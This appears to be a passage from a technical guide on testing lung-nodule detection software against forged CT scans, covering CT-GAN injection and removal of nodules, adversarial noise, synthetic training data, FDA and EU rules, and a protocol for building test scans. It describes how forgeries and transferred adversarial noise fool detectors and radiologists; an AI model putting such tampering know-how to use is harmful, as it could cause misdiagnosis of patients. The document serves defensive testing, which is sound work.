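A mark is not good evidence of forgery, even though all four ratios are below 1. If the software had marked two more real nodules, its ratio would have been exactly 1. The fabricated nodules were also large, while some of the real ones may have been smaller and easier to miss. The safest conclusion is that the ratio is close to 1.

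The same software marked none of the 15 benign findings in the authentic scans. Even if its true error rate on such findings were one in five, a mark would multiply the odds that a finding is a cancer-like nodule rather than a benign one by more than four. A mark is therefore good evidence that the image shows a suspicious nodule, but it is no evidence that the patient had the nodule when scanned.

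A missing mark is equally unhelpful for detecting a removal. The software left 57 of 61 erased nodules and all 15 benign findings unmarked, so when a mark is missing, the odds that nothing was erased rise by only 7%.

A human reader and the software make the same error on a falsified scan because both get their information about the patient's body only from the scan. If the scan is genuine, only reading errors remain, and people and software make different ones, so the software's second opinion is valuable. *Performance of computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT* compared two human readers with detection software on 400 genuine scans from the NELSON screening trial. Of 151 findings that needed further evaluation, the two readers together caught 78.1% and the software 96.7%. The software alone caught 33, one of which doctors diagnosed as lung cancer the following year.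 Most of the nodules the readers missed were attached to other structures, usually blood vessels.

Even this study could not measure shared errors. The expert panel examined only findings that a reader or the software had marked, so it did not count nodules that both the readers and the software missed.

Agreement between readers is far more informative when their errors are independent. Suppose two readers each accept 90% of real nodules and 10% of fabricated ones, so one reader's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 9. If their errors are independent, both accept 81% of the real nodules and 1% of the fabricated ones, for a ratio of 81. If they always accept the same nodules, the second reader adds no information and the ratio stays at 9. The 2019 readers each had a ratio near 1, so their agreement would not support authenticity even if their errors were independent. Independent evidence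 has to come from outside the altered file, such as from an earlier scan stored elsewhere or a tissue sample.

Mirsky and colleagues report that the radiologists and the software agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. This statistic is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They conclude that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results. A kappa this high is reassuring in an ordinary study, but kappa measures whether readers agree, not whether they are right. Here it partly reflects how consistently the forgeries fooled the readers. More readers would have given stronger evidence of what the images showed, but no more information about the patients.

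### Detectors trained on synthetic nodules

Some developers even train a detector to accept synthetic nodules. Rare and faint nodules are hard to collect, so they make their own and add them to the training data with the label "nodule". Training then penalizes the detector whenever it misses one.

In *Detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiographs*, Hanaoka, Nomura and colleagues (2024) trained a detector for chest X-rays entirely on synthetic images and then tested it on real patients. They first trained a generative network on 45,808 normal X-rays to produce artificial images of healthy chests. They built each nodule from overlapping spheres, projected it onto the flat image as an X-ray machine would, and used the generative network to blend it in. This gave them 131,072 pairs of images, each showing the same chest with and without a nodule. They held back 128 pairs to decide when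 to stop training.

The training made direct use of the pairs. Besides a standard term for outlining the nodule and a penalty for any response to the healthy image, the loss included this term:

−min(1, m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ is the network's strongest output inside the nodule's outline when the nodule is there, and m₋ is its strongest output at the same place in the healthy version. If the two are 0.9 and 0.2, the term is −0.7, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when the gap is 1 or more. The two images are much like the "before" and "after" of an injection. Training rewards the network for responding to the difference, with "nodule" as the correct answer.

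The test set was a Japanese collection of X-rays in which CT had confirmed whether each patient had a nodule. For comparison, Hanaoka and colleagues trained two general-purpose object detectors, RetinaNet and SSD, on their synthetic images.

| Detector | Training images | Sensitivity at 0.2 false positives per image | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Synthetic | 5.8% | 0.668 |
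| SSD | Synthetic | 13.6% | 0.691 |
| Hanaoka and colleagues' network | Synthetic | 50.7% | 0.823 |
| The same network, fine-tuned | Synthetic, then real | 68.8% | 0.849 |

For the last row, they fine-tuned the network on all the real cases except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every case.

A network that had never trained on a real nodule found half of the real nodules in a test. Its area under the curve, which measures only how well it judged whether an image contained a nodule, was close to the radiologists' average of 0.833 in an earlier study of the same images. It was much worse than radiologists at locating nodules. It found 39.0% at 0.08 false positives per image, while general radiologists had found 64% at a similar rate and chest radiologists 77%. The test also used a single collection of old, digitized films, and finding nodules on flat X-rays is a different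 problem from finding them on CT.

The synthetic nodules did not have to be very convincing. Three radiologists looked at 100 real and 100 synthetic X-rays with nodules, and recognised 100%, 93% and 77% of the synthetic ones. They also called 18 to 39% of the real ones fake. Judging by their initials, all three co-wrote the paper, so they probably knew what to look for, and the artificial chests may have helped them identify the fakes as much as the nodules did. Still, the result suggests that a detector can learn to find nodules from much coarser features than a person would use to spot a fake.

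Most developers mix synthetic nodules with real ones. *Curriculum Learning with Synthetic Data for Enhanced Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2025) reports comparable accuracy on chest X-rays with 57.8% fewer real training images. *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) describes adding 2,000 to 8,000 synthetic nodules to about 10,000 real ones. The detector improved on every test set, but the gains levelled off. One score rose from 0.856 to 0.894 with 6,000 synthetic nodules, then fell to 0.886 with 8,000. On CT, Wang and colleagues found that their synthetic ground-glass nodules helped a classifier in most cases, though its precision fell when they used only a tenth of the real data.

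Some researchers also use synthetic nodules to test detectors. Schultheiss, Schmette and colleagues (2021), in *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data*, inserted artificial nodules into CT volumes, computed X-rays from them, and compared nine radiologists with two networks. The advantage was knowing exactly where every nodule was. In such a test, software that ignored a nodule because it was artificial would score a miss. *NodMAISI* (2025) uses a detector to judge the generator, and rates its new generator above the predecessor partly because the detector finds more of the new one's nodules.

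Researchers were using fabricated nodules to test and improve detection software before modern neural networks. *Automatic detection of small lung nodules on CT*, from 2003, describes a rule-based program that its developers tested on simulated spheres and ellipsoids. They argued that simulated nodules may not need to be as lifelike for testing software as for testing people, because their program depended on shape and on the difference in density from the surrounding lung. For *Exploring synthetic datasets for computer-aided detection*, researchers scanned 48 artificial nodules in a model chest and used the images to make detection software better at rejecting false alarms.

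Training on synthetic nodules does not explain the 2019 result, because Liao and colleagues describe flipping, resizing and rotating real training images but mention no synthetic nodules. It matters for newer products, whose developers may have trained them to accept the kind of image a forger would produce.

### What a confidence score measures

One might expect a strange input to get a low score. But the score compares only two possibilities, nodule and other tissue. Liao and colleagues' detector computes a raw number o for each box and converts it into a score:

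p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−o))

A raw number of 0 gives a score of 50%, 3 gives 95.3%, and 6 gives 99.8%. In a well-trained network of this kind, the raw number approximates the logarithm of a ratio:

o ≈ ln [P(patch | nodule) × P(nodule)] − ln [P(patch | other) × P(other)]

Suppose that nodules and other tissue are equally common in training. If one kind of patch makes up one in 1,000 nodule patches and one in 100,000 of the others, the ratio is 100 and the score is 99.0%. A second kind makes up one in a billion nodule patches and one in 100 billion of the others. The training data almost certainly contained nothing like it, but it also scores 99.0%, because the score depends on the ratio, which is still 100, and not on how rare the patch is.

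In practice, the score may be even less reliable for the second patch. The network was trained on no similar examples, so it extrapolates. Its last step computes a weighted sum of features, which is then converted to a percentage. If an odd input doubles every feature, the sum roughly doubles too, and a score of 95.3% becomes 99.8%. An unfamiliar input can therefore get a higher score than a typical nodule.

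Mirsky and colleagues warn about "closed world assumptions". In a two-class detector, the assumption is that every input is either a nodule or ordinary tissue from an authentic scan, and the software cannot report that an input is neither. When Liao and colleagues' detector finds fewer than five candidates, the program passes blank images to the malignancy classifier to bring the total to five, and the classifier returns a cancer probability for each blank image.

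A separate check for unfamiliar inputs would help with some strange scans, but a good fabricated nodule closely resembles the training data and might well pass. Raising the score threshold would not solve the problem either, because at the setting used in the 2019 trial, the software already missed two real nodules but detected every fabricated one.

### When "brittle" is the right word

The 2019 result can look like a case of brittle AI. In the blind trial, the software correctly classified all 20 patients with authentic scans but misclassified nearly all those with altered scans, though CT-GAN had changed only small regions of each chest. Mirsky and colleagues call CT-GAN "an effective adversarial machine learning attack", which puts it in the same category as adversarial noise.

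The alternative view is that the classifier worked correctly, because its task was to detect whether an image showed a cancerous-looking nodule, and the image did. On this view, the mistake was to treat its output as a finding about the patient. The classifier could not establish such a finding, which depends on whether the image is authentic.

Osuala and colleagues define robustness as a model's ability to remain accurate when its input varies, for example in noise, resolution or contrast. A brittle model, then, easily loses accuracy when the input varies in these ways. These variations leave the anatomy in the image unchanged, so the correct reading stays the same, whereas injecting or removing a nodule changes the anatomy shown.

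| Manipulation | What the image shows afterwards | Software's output if the manipulation succeeds | Correct about the image? | Correct about the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | A nodule | Nodule marked | Yes | No |
| Removal | Normal lung | Nothing marked | Yes | No |
| Adversarial noise | The same anatomy as before | Real nodule missed, or false one marked | No | No |

The altered image shows a large nodule, and the radiologists marked 32 or 33 of the 34 injected nodules. A detector that ignored these nodules would probably also ignore similar real ones, so detecting them is not a sign that the software is brittle.

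A scan can contain evidence that a nodule is fabricated. Zingarini and colleagues' retrained network could usually tell altered tissue from authentic tissue, and the radiologists did better on injected nodules once they knew to look for forgeries. This software could not tell fabricated nodules from real ones because its developers had given it neither labels nor an output for authenticity. For a patient facing unnecessary surgery, that design gap is as serious as any other error.

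The judgement on injection would change if the software also marked forgeries that look wrong. The crude cut-and-paste nodules would have been a useful test. A detector that marked those would be relying on coarse cues, though a radiologist might still agree that the pasted object looks like a nodule. It would be fair to call the software brittle if it marked lumps that no radiologist would take for a nodule.

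Erased nodules are even weaker evidence that the software is brittle. It missed 57 of the 61, and the three radiologists missed 57, 58 and 59, because there was usually nothing left to find. In *M3Dsynth*, the manipulation left a smaller nodule behind, so the classifier's lower scores were reasonable.

One of the failed removals shows that scoring only the diagnosis can mislead. The reader mistook leftover noise for a ground-glass nodule, but gets credit for a correct diagnosis because the patient did have a nodule there. If the reader was the software, this correct diagnosis is better evidence of brittleness than the 57 misses.

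A detector that fails on adversarial noise is brittle. The nodule is still plainly visible and a radiologist would still mark it, but the software's answer changes because of pixel shifts that have no anatomical meaning. When Liu and colleagues demonstrated such noise, the detector was wrong about the image itself. But an attacker has to calculate this noise against a particular model, so a detector that fails on it may still cope well with the ordinary noise of a low-dose scan. A detector that misses a nodule when the hospital changes scanner or slice thickness is brittle in a more everyday way, because it fails without an attacker.

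Brittleness and acceptance of forged nodules need different remedies. Developers can make a detector less brittle by training it on more varied and noisier scans with the same labels, but this will not make it reject a good forgery. If the extra data includes synthetic nodules labelled as real, the detector will accept forgeries more readily. To recognise fabricated nodules, the detector needs training examples labelled as fabricated. Otherwise, the hospital needs another way to establish that the scan is authentic.

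## Deciding what a robustness test must cover

A manufacturer's intended-use statement describes what the software does, on which scans and for which readers. For each phrase in the statement, a tester can ask what change to a scan would make that phrase untrue, and add that change to the list of tests.

Two products with the same detector can need different lists of what to test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that the right validation method depends on the intended use. For image-analysis software, FDA distinguishes a standalone test, which compares the software's output with the correct answer, from a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. Reader studies are usually the main evidence for products that help a doctor decide,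 but standalone results matter more as a product makes more of the decision alone.

### Which error harms the patient

For software sold for detection, the most harmful error is to miss a cancer that the radiologist also misses. Missing a nodule that every radiologist finds does little damage. A false mark usually takes a few seconds to dismiss, but if the radiologist accepts it, the patient may face months of repeat scans. The tester therefore needs the radiologist's answer as well as the software's.

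Software sold for measurement can find every nodule and still send patients the wrong way. For a nodule of 250 to 500 mm³, rescanned after three months, the doubling-time formula gives the growth that triggers a referral at the European limit of 250 days:

V₂ / V₁ = 2^(t / VDT) = 2^(91 / 250) ≈ 1.29

An apparent 29% increase in volume is enough to count as growth. For a nodule of 300 mm³, about 8.3 mm across, that adds a little over 0.7 mm to the diameter, roughly the width of one voxel. Overestimating growth leads to an unnecessary work-up, and underestimating it delays the diagnosis of a growing cancer until the next scan.

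A malignancy score that is too high can send a patient with a harmless nodule to biopsy or surgery, and one that is too low can delay treatment. Either error matters only if it moves the score across the level at which the hospital acts. If a hospital refers patients at 50%, an alteration that raises a score from 10% to 40% changes nothing for the patient, while one that raises it from 48% to 52% leads to a referral. A tester who reported only the average change in score would wrongly rank the first alteration as more serious.

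When the software is used to rule out disease, no radiologist looks at the scans it clears, so a false negative is the worst error and removing a nodule is the obvious attack. An injected nodule would bring the scan to a radiologist, but the radiologists in the 2019 experiment rarely recognised fabricated nodules without a warning.

### What can change in the image

The table lists the changes a test should cover. The factor in the second column determines who could carry out the attack and what access the tester needs.

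| Change in the image | What the forger must know about the software | Expected failure | Evidence the test should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Nothing | The software marks the fabricated nodule and may score it as malignant | Marks and scores on the same scan before and after, and the marking rate for real nodules of similar size |
| Removal | Nothing | No mark, or a scan classed as negative | Share of previously marked nodules that lose their mark |
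| Altered size or growth | Nothing about the model, though the published size limits help | Wrong size category or doubling time | Volumes before and after, alongside the spread of repeat measurements |
| Adversarial noise | The model's internals, or its answers to many trial scans, or a similar model | Real nodule missed or false one marked, with the anatomy unchanged | Results alongside those for random noise of the same strength |
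| Lower dose | No forger involved | Faint nodules missed, more false marks | Sensitivity and false positives per scan at each noise level |
| Different reconstruction | No forger involved | Marks gained or lost, volumes changed | Results for one scan reconstructed in several ways |
| Thicker slices | No forger involved | Small nodules missed, volumes wrong | Results for one scan at several slice thicknesses |

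A forger can inject or remove a nodule without knowing how the detection software works, because the forgery changes what the image shows. Mirsky and colleagues trained CT-GAN against its own discriminator, not against the software they later tested. A hospital with suitable test scans can therefore test a closed commercial product against both manipulations without the manufacturer's help.

The usual method of calculating adversarial noise needs the model's internal weights, which a hospital rarely has. A tester without them can calculate the noise against a similar public model and see whether it also works on the product. If the noise fails, that doesn't show the product is robust, because the public model may have been too different. Only the manufacturer can easily run the stronger test, which uses the product's own weights, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer for the results.

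Besides the altered and unaltered scans, the tester should run a third copy in which an empty patch of lung has been processed in the same way, but no nodule has been added or erased. All three should go through the same software version. If the software marks that patch, it is responding to the editing and not to a nodule.

An injection test also needs a different pass criterion from the rest. A detector that rarely marks injected nodules would probably miss similar real ones too, so a low marking rate is the wrong goal. The test is still worth running because it gives one of the two rates in the likelihood ratio. It can also show whether anything else in the installation stops the altered scan, such as a file check or a comparison with an earlier scan.

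### Ordinary variation as the baseline

A different dose, scanner or reconstruction setting can change the software's output even when nobody has tampered with the scan. A tester who has not measured these effects cannot tell how much of a failure is due to tampering.

Suppose a product marks 90 of 100 real nodules. After the tester erases all 100, the product still marks five of those 90 places. Removal therefore eliminated 85 of the 90 original marks, or 94%. The other ten nodules are excluded because the product missed them before removal.

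The baseline matters even more for growth. Suppose a 300 mm³ nodule has not changed in three months. If the software measures it 10% too small on the first scan and 10% too large on the second, the calculated doubling time is 314 days, and the patient is not referred. With errors of 15%, it is 209 days, and the patient is referred for growth that never happened. A tester who has altered a nodule's size needs to know how often the product reports false growth on unaltered scans.

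Katase and colleagues tested their Fujifilm system at different doses. They placed five artificial nodules in a phantom, a physical model of a chest, and scanned it at four noise levels. They did this five times with the nodules in random positions, giving 25 nodules at each level. The noise level is the standard deviation of the voxel values in tissue that should look uniform. Japanese guidelines set it at 10 to 12 for diagnostic chest scans and 20 to 25 for lung cancer screening, where the dose is lower. Noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so raising the noise level from 10 to 25 means cutting the dose to about a sixth if nothing else changes.

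| Noise level | Nodules found | False positives per scan | CPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 of 25 | 0.6 | 0.951 |
| 15 | 24 of 25 | 0.4 | 0.950 |
| 20 | 24 of 25 | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| 25 | 24 of 25 | 0.8 | 0.950 |

The system was steady across the whole range. This may be partly because Katase and colleagues added random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2. If they measured that on the network's 0-to-1 scale, the strongest noise was equivalent to 360 HU, far more than in any real scan in the test.

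However, finding 24 of 25 nodules is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%, so a moderate drop in sensitivity at low dose could have gone unnoticed. The artificial nodules were also neat objects of two densities, whereas real ones are often faint or irregular. On patients' scans, most of the nodules the system missed were faint ground-glass nodules with blurred edges, had unusual shapes, or lay next to the diaphragm.

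The choice of scanner is a bigger limitation. Katase and colleagues ran the phantom test on a single Canon machine, with 2 mm slices and one type of reconstruction. Canon's scanner business was formerly Toshiba's, and Toshiba scanners produced 1,001 of the 1,997 training scans. Philips scanners produced only 62. The test therefore used the make of scanner most common in the training data, and a hospital with Philips machines learns little from it.

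The system made 4.15 more false marks per scan on scans from another hospital, in Porto, than on those from LIDC-IDRI. If labelling does not explain the difference, a programme with 10,000 scans a year would have about 41,500 more false marks to check, affecting more patients than most tampering scenarios would.

A phantom suits dose tests because nobody can justify irradiating a patient four times to test software. Reconstruction and slice thickness are easier to test because, if the hospital still has a scan's raw data, it can reconstruct the scan with a sharper or smoother filter, or in thicker slices, without further radiation. The patient and the nodule stay the same, so any change in the software's marks comes from the settings.

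### What regulators ask for

Neither FDA nor the European Union (EU) specifically requires a test on fabricated findings. Manufacturers may still need one, because both expect them to consider inputs that someone has altered.

FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and in July 2026 its website still labelled the document a draft and "not for implementation". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on FDA's lower-priority B-list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. Anyone relying on the draft should first check whether FDA has replaced it.

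The draft is most useful to a tester for its advice on ordinary validation. FDA recommends that test data come from different sites from the training data, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also advises manufacturers to set the criteria for success in advance, report results by subgroup, including by imaging equipment, and assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" as far as the risk warrants. A change of scanner is clearly one such change. After the 2019 experiment, one could argue that tampering is another, but FDA does not say so in that passage.

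FDA also recommends processing test data only in ways that represent the data the software will process in real use, and explaining how any synthetic data were made and why they suit the purpose. Fabricated nodules therefore belong in a separate set of test scans, because mixing them into the main set would distort the sensitivity the manufacturer reports for patients.

In the draft's cybersecurity section, FDA lists "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs to make a model misclassify them. At minimum, it recommends fuzz testing, which feeds malformed data to the software, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither has to include a fabricated nodule. A scan containing a fabricated nodule is a well-formed file with ordinary pixel values, so software could pass every fuzz test and still mark the nodule.

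FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued as final guidance on 3 February 2026, is non-binding, but section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of connected devices to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. FDA recommends that manufacturers draw up a threat model, which is a structured account of how someone might attack the device, and then test whether each protection works. This recommendation is the most direct route to a test on fabricated findings, because a manufacturer whose threat model includes altered scans should have evidence that its protection against them works. A buyer can ask why if the threat model leaves altered scans out.

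FDA also recommends checking that incoming data have not changed in transit or in storage, but warns that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity". If someone alters a scan before the hospital digitally signs it, the altered scan will pass the signature check.

FDA reviewers may go further than the guidance. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a sharp rise in AI-specific security questions from FDA, including about products whose only connection is a USB port.

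In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. This covers AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law, as diagnostic software generally does. Where appropriate, the systems must include protections against inputs designed to make the model make mistakes. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test.

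These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI medical devices remain high-risk, although some manufacturers had hoped for an exemption as well as a delay. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, notes that these devices must meet both the AI Act and the device regulations.

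*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published in 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. NIST offers it as a voluntary reference and requires no tests. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, and in a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A tester can use these terms to record what access each test assumed the attacker had.

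None of these texts makes clear whether a fabricated nodule counts as an attack on the model, since software that marks one is wrong only about the patient, not about the image. FDA's draft defines the reference standard, against which a manufacturer judges its software, as the best available truth about the condition of each patient, case or record. Marking a fabricated nodule is an error if that means the truth about the patient, but correct if it means the truth about the image. A tester should record the result under both readings, since a manufacturer could otherwise choose the one that makes its software look better.

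### A coverage list for a second reader in screening

Suppose a screening programme is considering a product with this intended use: "Marks solid and part-solid nodules of 5 to 30 mm on low-dose chest CT with slices of up to 1.5 mm, for a radiologist who has already read the scan. Measures the volume of each nodule and its growth since an earlier scan."

"Solid and part-solid" means that the test needs enough nodules of both types, with results reported separately. Ground-glass nodules fall outside the claim, but the programme's patients will have them, so the tester should include some and record how many the product leaves unmarked. "5 to 30 mm" covers all the European size limits, and the scans should include nodules just above and below each one. "Up to 1.5 mm" is a reason to test 3 mm slices as well, to see whether the product refuses the scan, warns the user or processes it without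 a warning. The statement includes no claim about malignancy, so the test doesn't need to cover it.

The phrase "for a radiologist who has already read the scan" means the software is a second reader. But for volume it is in effect the first and only reader, because few radiologists will outline a nodule by hand on every slice to check the software's figure. A volume error may therefore affect the decision about the next scan without the radiologist's check that a detection error would get. For this reason, measurement comes near the top of the list of things to test, above the more dramatic manipulations.

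| Priority | Test | Scans needed | Result to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary performance | Genuine scans from every scanner model in the programme | Sensitivity and false positives per scan for each scanner and nodule type |
| 2 | Repeat measurement | Phantom scans at several doses, and patients' scans reconstructed in several ways | Spread of volumes for an unchanged nodule, and how often it changes category |
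| 3 | Altered size and growth | Pairs of scans in which the tester has altered the nodule in only one | Wrong referrals and missed referrals, compared with test 2 |
| 4 | Injection | Scans before and after, with fabricated nodules near 6 mm as well as large ones | New marks, and any warning from the installed system |
| 5 | Removal | Scans with nodules that the product marked beforehand | Marks lost, and any warning |
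| 6 | Radiologist with software | A mixture of genuine and altered scans | How often the marks change the radiologist's decision, and in which direction |
| 7 | Adversarial noise | The manufacturer's own results, or noise calculated on a public model | Marks changed, compared with random noise |

In test 3, the tester should alter the earlier scan in some pairs and the later one in others. A forger can make an unchanged nodule appear to have grown by shrinking it in the archived earlier scan and leaving the later scan untouched.

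Test 4 includes small nodules because the 2019 experiment provides little evidence about them. Test 5 ranks below Test 4 for this product because a removal that fools the radiologist will usually fool the software too, leaving the patient no worse off than without the software. But if the software flags an injected nodule, it may make a doubtful radiologist more certain that the nodule is real.

The ranking depends on how the programme uses the product. If the programme later lets the software clear scans that no radiologist reads, removal and missed nodules rank highest, and the second-reader results do not support the new use.

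## Building test scans and scoring the software

The tester makes several versions of the same scan that differ in one respect at a time, to separate the software's response to a nodule from its response to the editing.

### Four versions of each scan

The tester begins with a genuine scan that contains one real nodule, and picks a second site in healthy lung where the software makes no mark. The two sites should have similar surroundings, since a nodule attached to a blood vessel is harder to detect than one with air all round it. The tester then prepares the versions in this order:

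1. The original, exactly as it came from the scanner.
2. A sham edit. The editing program processes both sites as it would for a forgery but leaves the anatomy unchanged. It puts the real nodule back where it was and fills the empty site with healthy lung.
3. An injected version, with a synthetic nodule at the empty site that matches the real one in size and density.
4. A removed version, in which healthy lung replaces the real nodule.

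A scan without a nodule yields only the first three.

The sham is easy to skip, but editing can leave traces even where the anatomy stays the same. In the typical sequence that Zingarini and colleagues describe, the program cuts a 32 mm cube out of the scan, rescales it to a grid of 32 points a side, evens out the brightness, uses the network to refill the middle, and then reverses the first steps and touches up the edges. The grid points are 1 mm apart, while a scanner's pixels are often about 0.7 mm wide, so rescaling the cube and restoring it loses some of the finest detail, and a detector might respond to the slight blur.

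| Comparison | Where | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original and sham | Empty site | Marks caused by the editing |
| Original and sham | Real nodule | Marks lost because of the editing |
| Sham and injected | Empty site | Response to the synthetic nodule itself |
| Sham and removed | Real nodule | Effect of taking the nodule away |
| Real nodule in the original, synthetic nodule in the injected version | Both sites | Whether the detector treats the two alike |

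A radiologist should check that each edit worked before the software is run. The injected nodule should be visible, the removed one should be gone, and the sham should not have lost a blood vessel. If the check comes later, the tester will already know the results and be tempted to discard inconvenient scans.

The tester then runs every version of the scan through the same software release at the threshold the hospital uses. A mark counts if it lies within the nodule's radius of the nodule's center, as in LUNA16, and the same radius applies when the site is empty. The tester also records the cancer probability, if the product gives one, and any marks elsewhere in the lungs, which should not change between versions. Altered scans should carry an invented patient's name and stay in a test installation, since one that entered the hospital's archive could lead to a real misdiagnosis.

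### Where the test nodules come from

The simplest source of a test nodule is a real one copied from another scan. The cut-and-paste fakes in the 2019 experiment had visible seams, but researchers at the FDA have developed a program that blends the copied region into its new surroundings. Ghanian, Pezeshk and colleagues (2018), in *Computational insertion of microcalcification clusters on mammograms*, tested it on breast X-rays. They copied clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer, from one breast into the other in the same patient. Experienced readers could barely tell the copies from the originals, with an area under the curve of 0.58 on 55 cases.

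In *Improving CAD performance by seamless insertion of pulmonary nodules* (2015), Pezeshk, Sahiner and colleagues from the same group copied nodules from a chest CT training set into new locations and trained a second system on the enlarged set. In several training scenarios, the second system was significantly better than the first at telling natural nodules from normal tissue, so the copies evidently kept features that a detector can use. *Seamless lesion insertion for data augmentation in CAD training* (Pezeshk, Petrick and colleagues, 2016) presents insertion as a way round the shortage of labelled medical scans. A tester should ask whether the manufacturer trained its product this way, because copied nodules would then be an unusually easy test.

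A nodule copied from one scan into another keeps the noise and blur of the original scan. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of a projection-domain lung nodule insertion technique in thoracic computed tomography*, avoided this by adding nodules to the scanner's raw data. They outlined 32 nodules from 21 patients, calculated how each would weaken the X-ray beams, and reconstructed the images with the nodules included, so each nodule took on the noise and blur of its new scan. Four readers who tried to tell the inserted nodules from the originals reached an area under the curve of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Testers can also make a sham scan easily by running the same reconstruction without adding a nodule. But the method needs the raw data, which many hospitals keep only briefly.

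Other researchers build nodules from a digital model, so they know the exact size and position of each one. Shin, Blietz and colleagues (2006), in *Insertion of virtual pulmonary nodules in CT data of the chest*, placed two nodules in each of 20 scans and adjusted their size, shape, margin and density to match the patient's own nodules. Ambrosini and O'Dell, in *Realistic simulated lung nodule dataset for testing CAD detection and sizing*, based theirs on the shapes of real tumours. Modelled nodules are the best choice for testing volume measurements, provided the insertion doesn't distort their size. *Techniques for virtual lung nodule insertion* (2017) describes a test for such distortion, in which researchers put 24 manufactured nodules inside a model chest, scanned it, and compared their volumes and shapes with those of nodules inserted by three programs.

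A test of tampering needs generative networks and diffusion models because they are closest to what a forger would use. They are also the hardest to control, because the tester can't fully specify what they will produce. Wang and colleagues showed clinicians 51 synthetic ground-glass nodules, and the clinicians judged 19 to be real. Some of the unconvincing ones were rectangular, with a uniform and very bright interior, and a detector that ignores such a shape should not be scored as having missed a nodule.

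### The 2017 realism study

Chuquicusma, Hussein and colleagues (2017), in *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks*, claim to have been the first to generate lung nodules with this type of network. They trained it on 1,145 nodules from LIDC-IDRI and showed the results to two radiologists, one with 13 years' experience and the other with four. Each of the 18 trials used a grid of 36 small images, which could be all real, all generated or mixed. Twelve of the grids contained generated nodules.

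As their headline result, Chuquicusma and colleagues report that they convinced the first radiologist that several generated nodules were real in 67% of the experiments, and the second radiologist in 100%. These percentages are shares of grids, not shares of generated nodules accepted as real, and the 67% fits eight of the 12 grids.

The results for real nodules help to interpret these figures. The first radiologist recognised only 58.56% of them as real, so he or she was suspicious of everything. The second recognised 93.52%, and may simply have called almost every image real. The two agreed on whether an image was real or generated 44.91% of the time, slightly less often than two people tossing coins. (The paper also gives 58.56% as the radiologists' agreement on which nodules were benign or malignant. That is a quite different quantity, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

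The test was also much easier for the forger than altering a real scan would be. The images were two-dimensional patches, 56 pixels a side, with almost none of the surrounding lung. The researchers had picked high-quality examples and run a noise filter over all the images, which removes some of the grain that might give a fake away. They did not test any detection software. The study is decent evidence that a small generated image can pass for a nodule, but a tester can't use it to predict what happens when that image is inserted into a full chest scan.

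### M3Dsynth as a ready-made test set

Testers can use M3Dsynth, the public collection of altered LIDC-IDRI scans from Zingarini and colleagues, instead of building a generator. In the table, "Pix2Pix" refers to CT-GAN's design, which is based on the general method of that name. CycleGAN is a network that learns to translate between two sets of images, here blanked-out cubes and complete ones.

| Generator | Injections | Removals | Total |
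|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pix | 2,009 | 509 | 2,518 |
| CycleGAN | 2,220 | 1,016 | 3,236 |
| Diffusion model | 2,009 | 814 | 2,823 |
| All | 6,238 | 2,339 | 8,577 |

The collection's great advantage is its three generators, which let the tester check whether a result depends on one of them. Zingarini and colleagues also assigned each patient to only one group, with 488 for training, 100 for validation and 150 for testing. But the 8,577 alterations are spread over 738 patients, nearly 12 per patient, so there are far fewer than 8,577 independent cases.

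M3Dsynth is a reasonable test of malignancy scores and of software that detects tampering, which a later section covers, but it is much less suited to testing nodule detectors. Most of its injections enlarge an existing nodule, which a detector may already have marked in the original scan, so a mark afterwards does not show that the detector responded to the synthetic tissue. Most of its removals only shrink a nodule, and a good detector should still mark what is left, so it would be wrong to count every remaining mark as a failed removal. Zingarini and colleagues avoided both problems by running only the malignancy classifier. Testing a detector requires injections at sites that were empty beforehand. The collection also has no sham edits.

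### Faults that spoil a test

Many detectors have trained on LIDC-IDRI, and testing software on scans it has trained on can give misleading results in either direction, as in the 2019 experiment. The manufacturer may not disclose its training data, but a hospital can avoid overlap by using its own scans taken after the software version was released, since these cannot have been in the training set. The generator shouldn't have trained on the test patients either.

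A tester who uses only one generator cannot separate the detector's behaviour from the generator's. *NodMAISI* compared real scans with two synthetic twins of each, one from a new generator and one from an older one, with the same organs and with nodules in the same places. One openly available detector was run on all three versions. In one collection, it found all 43 real nodules under 10 mm, 30 of their twins from the new generator, and only two from the older one.

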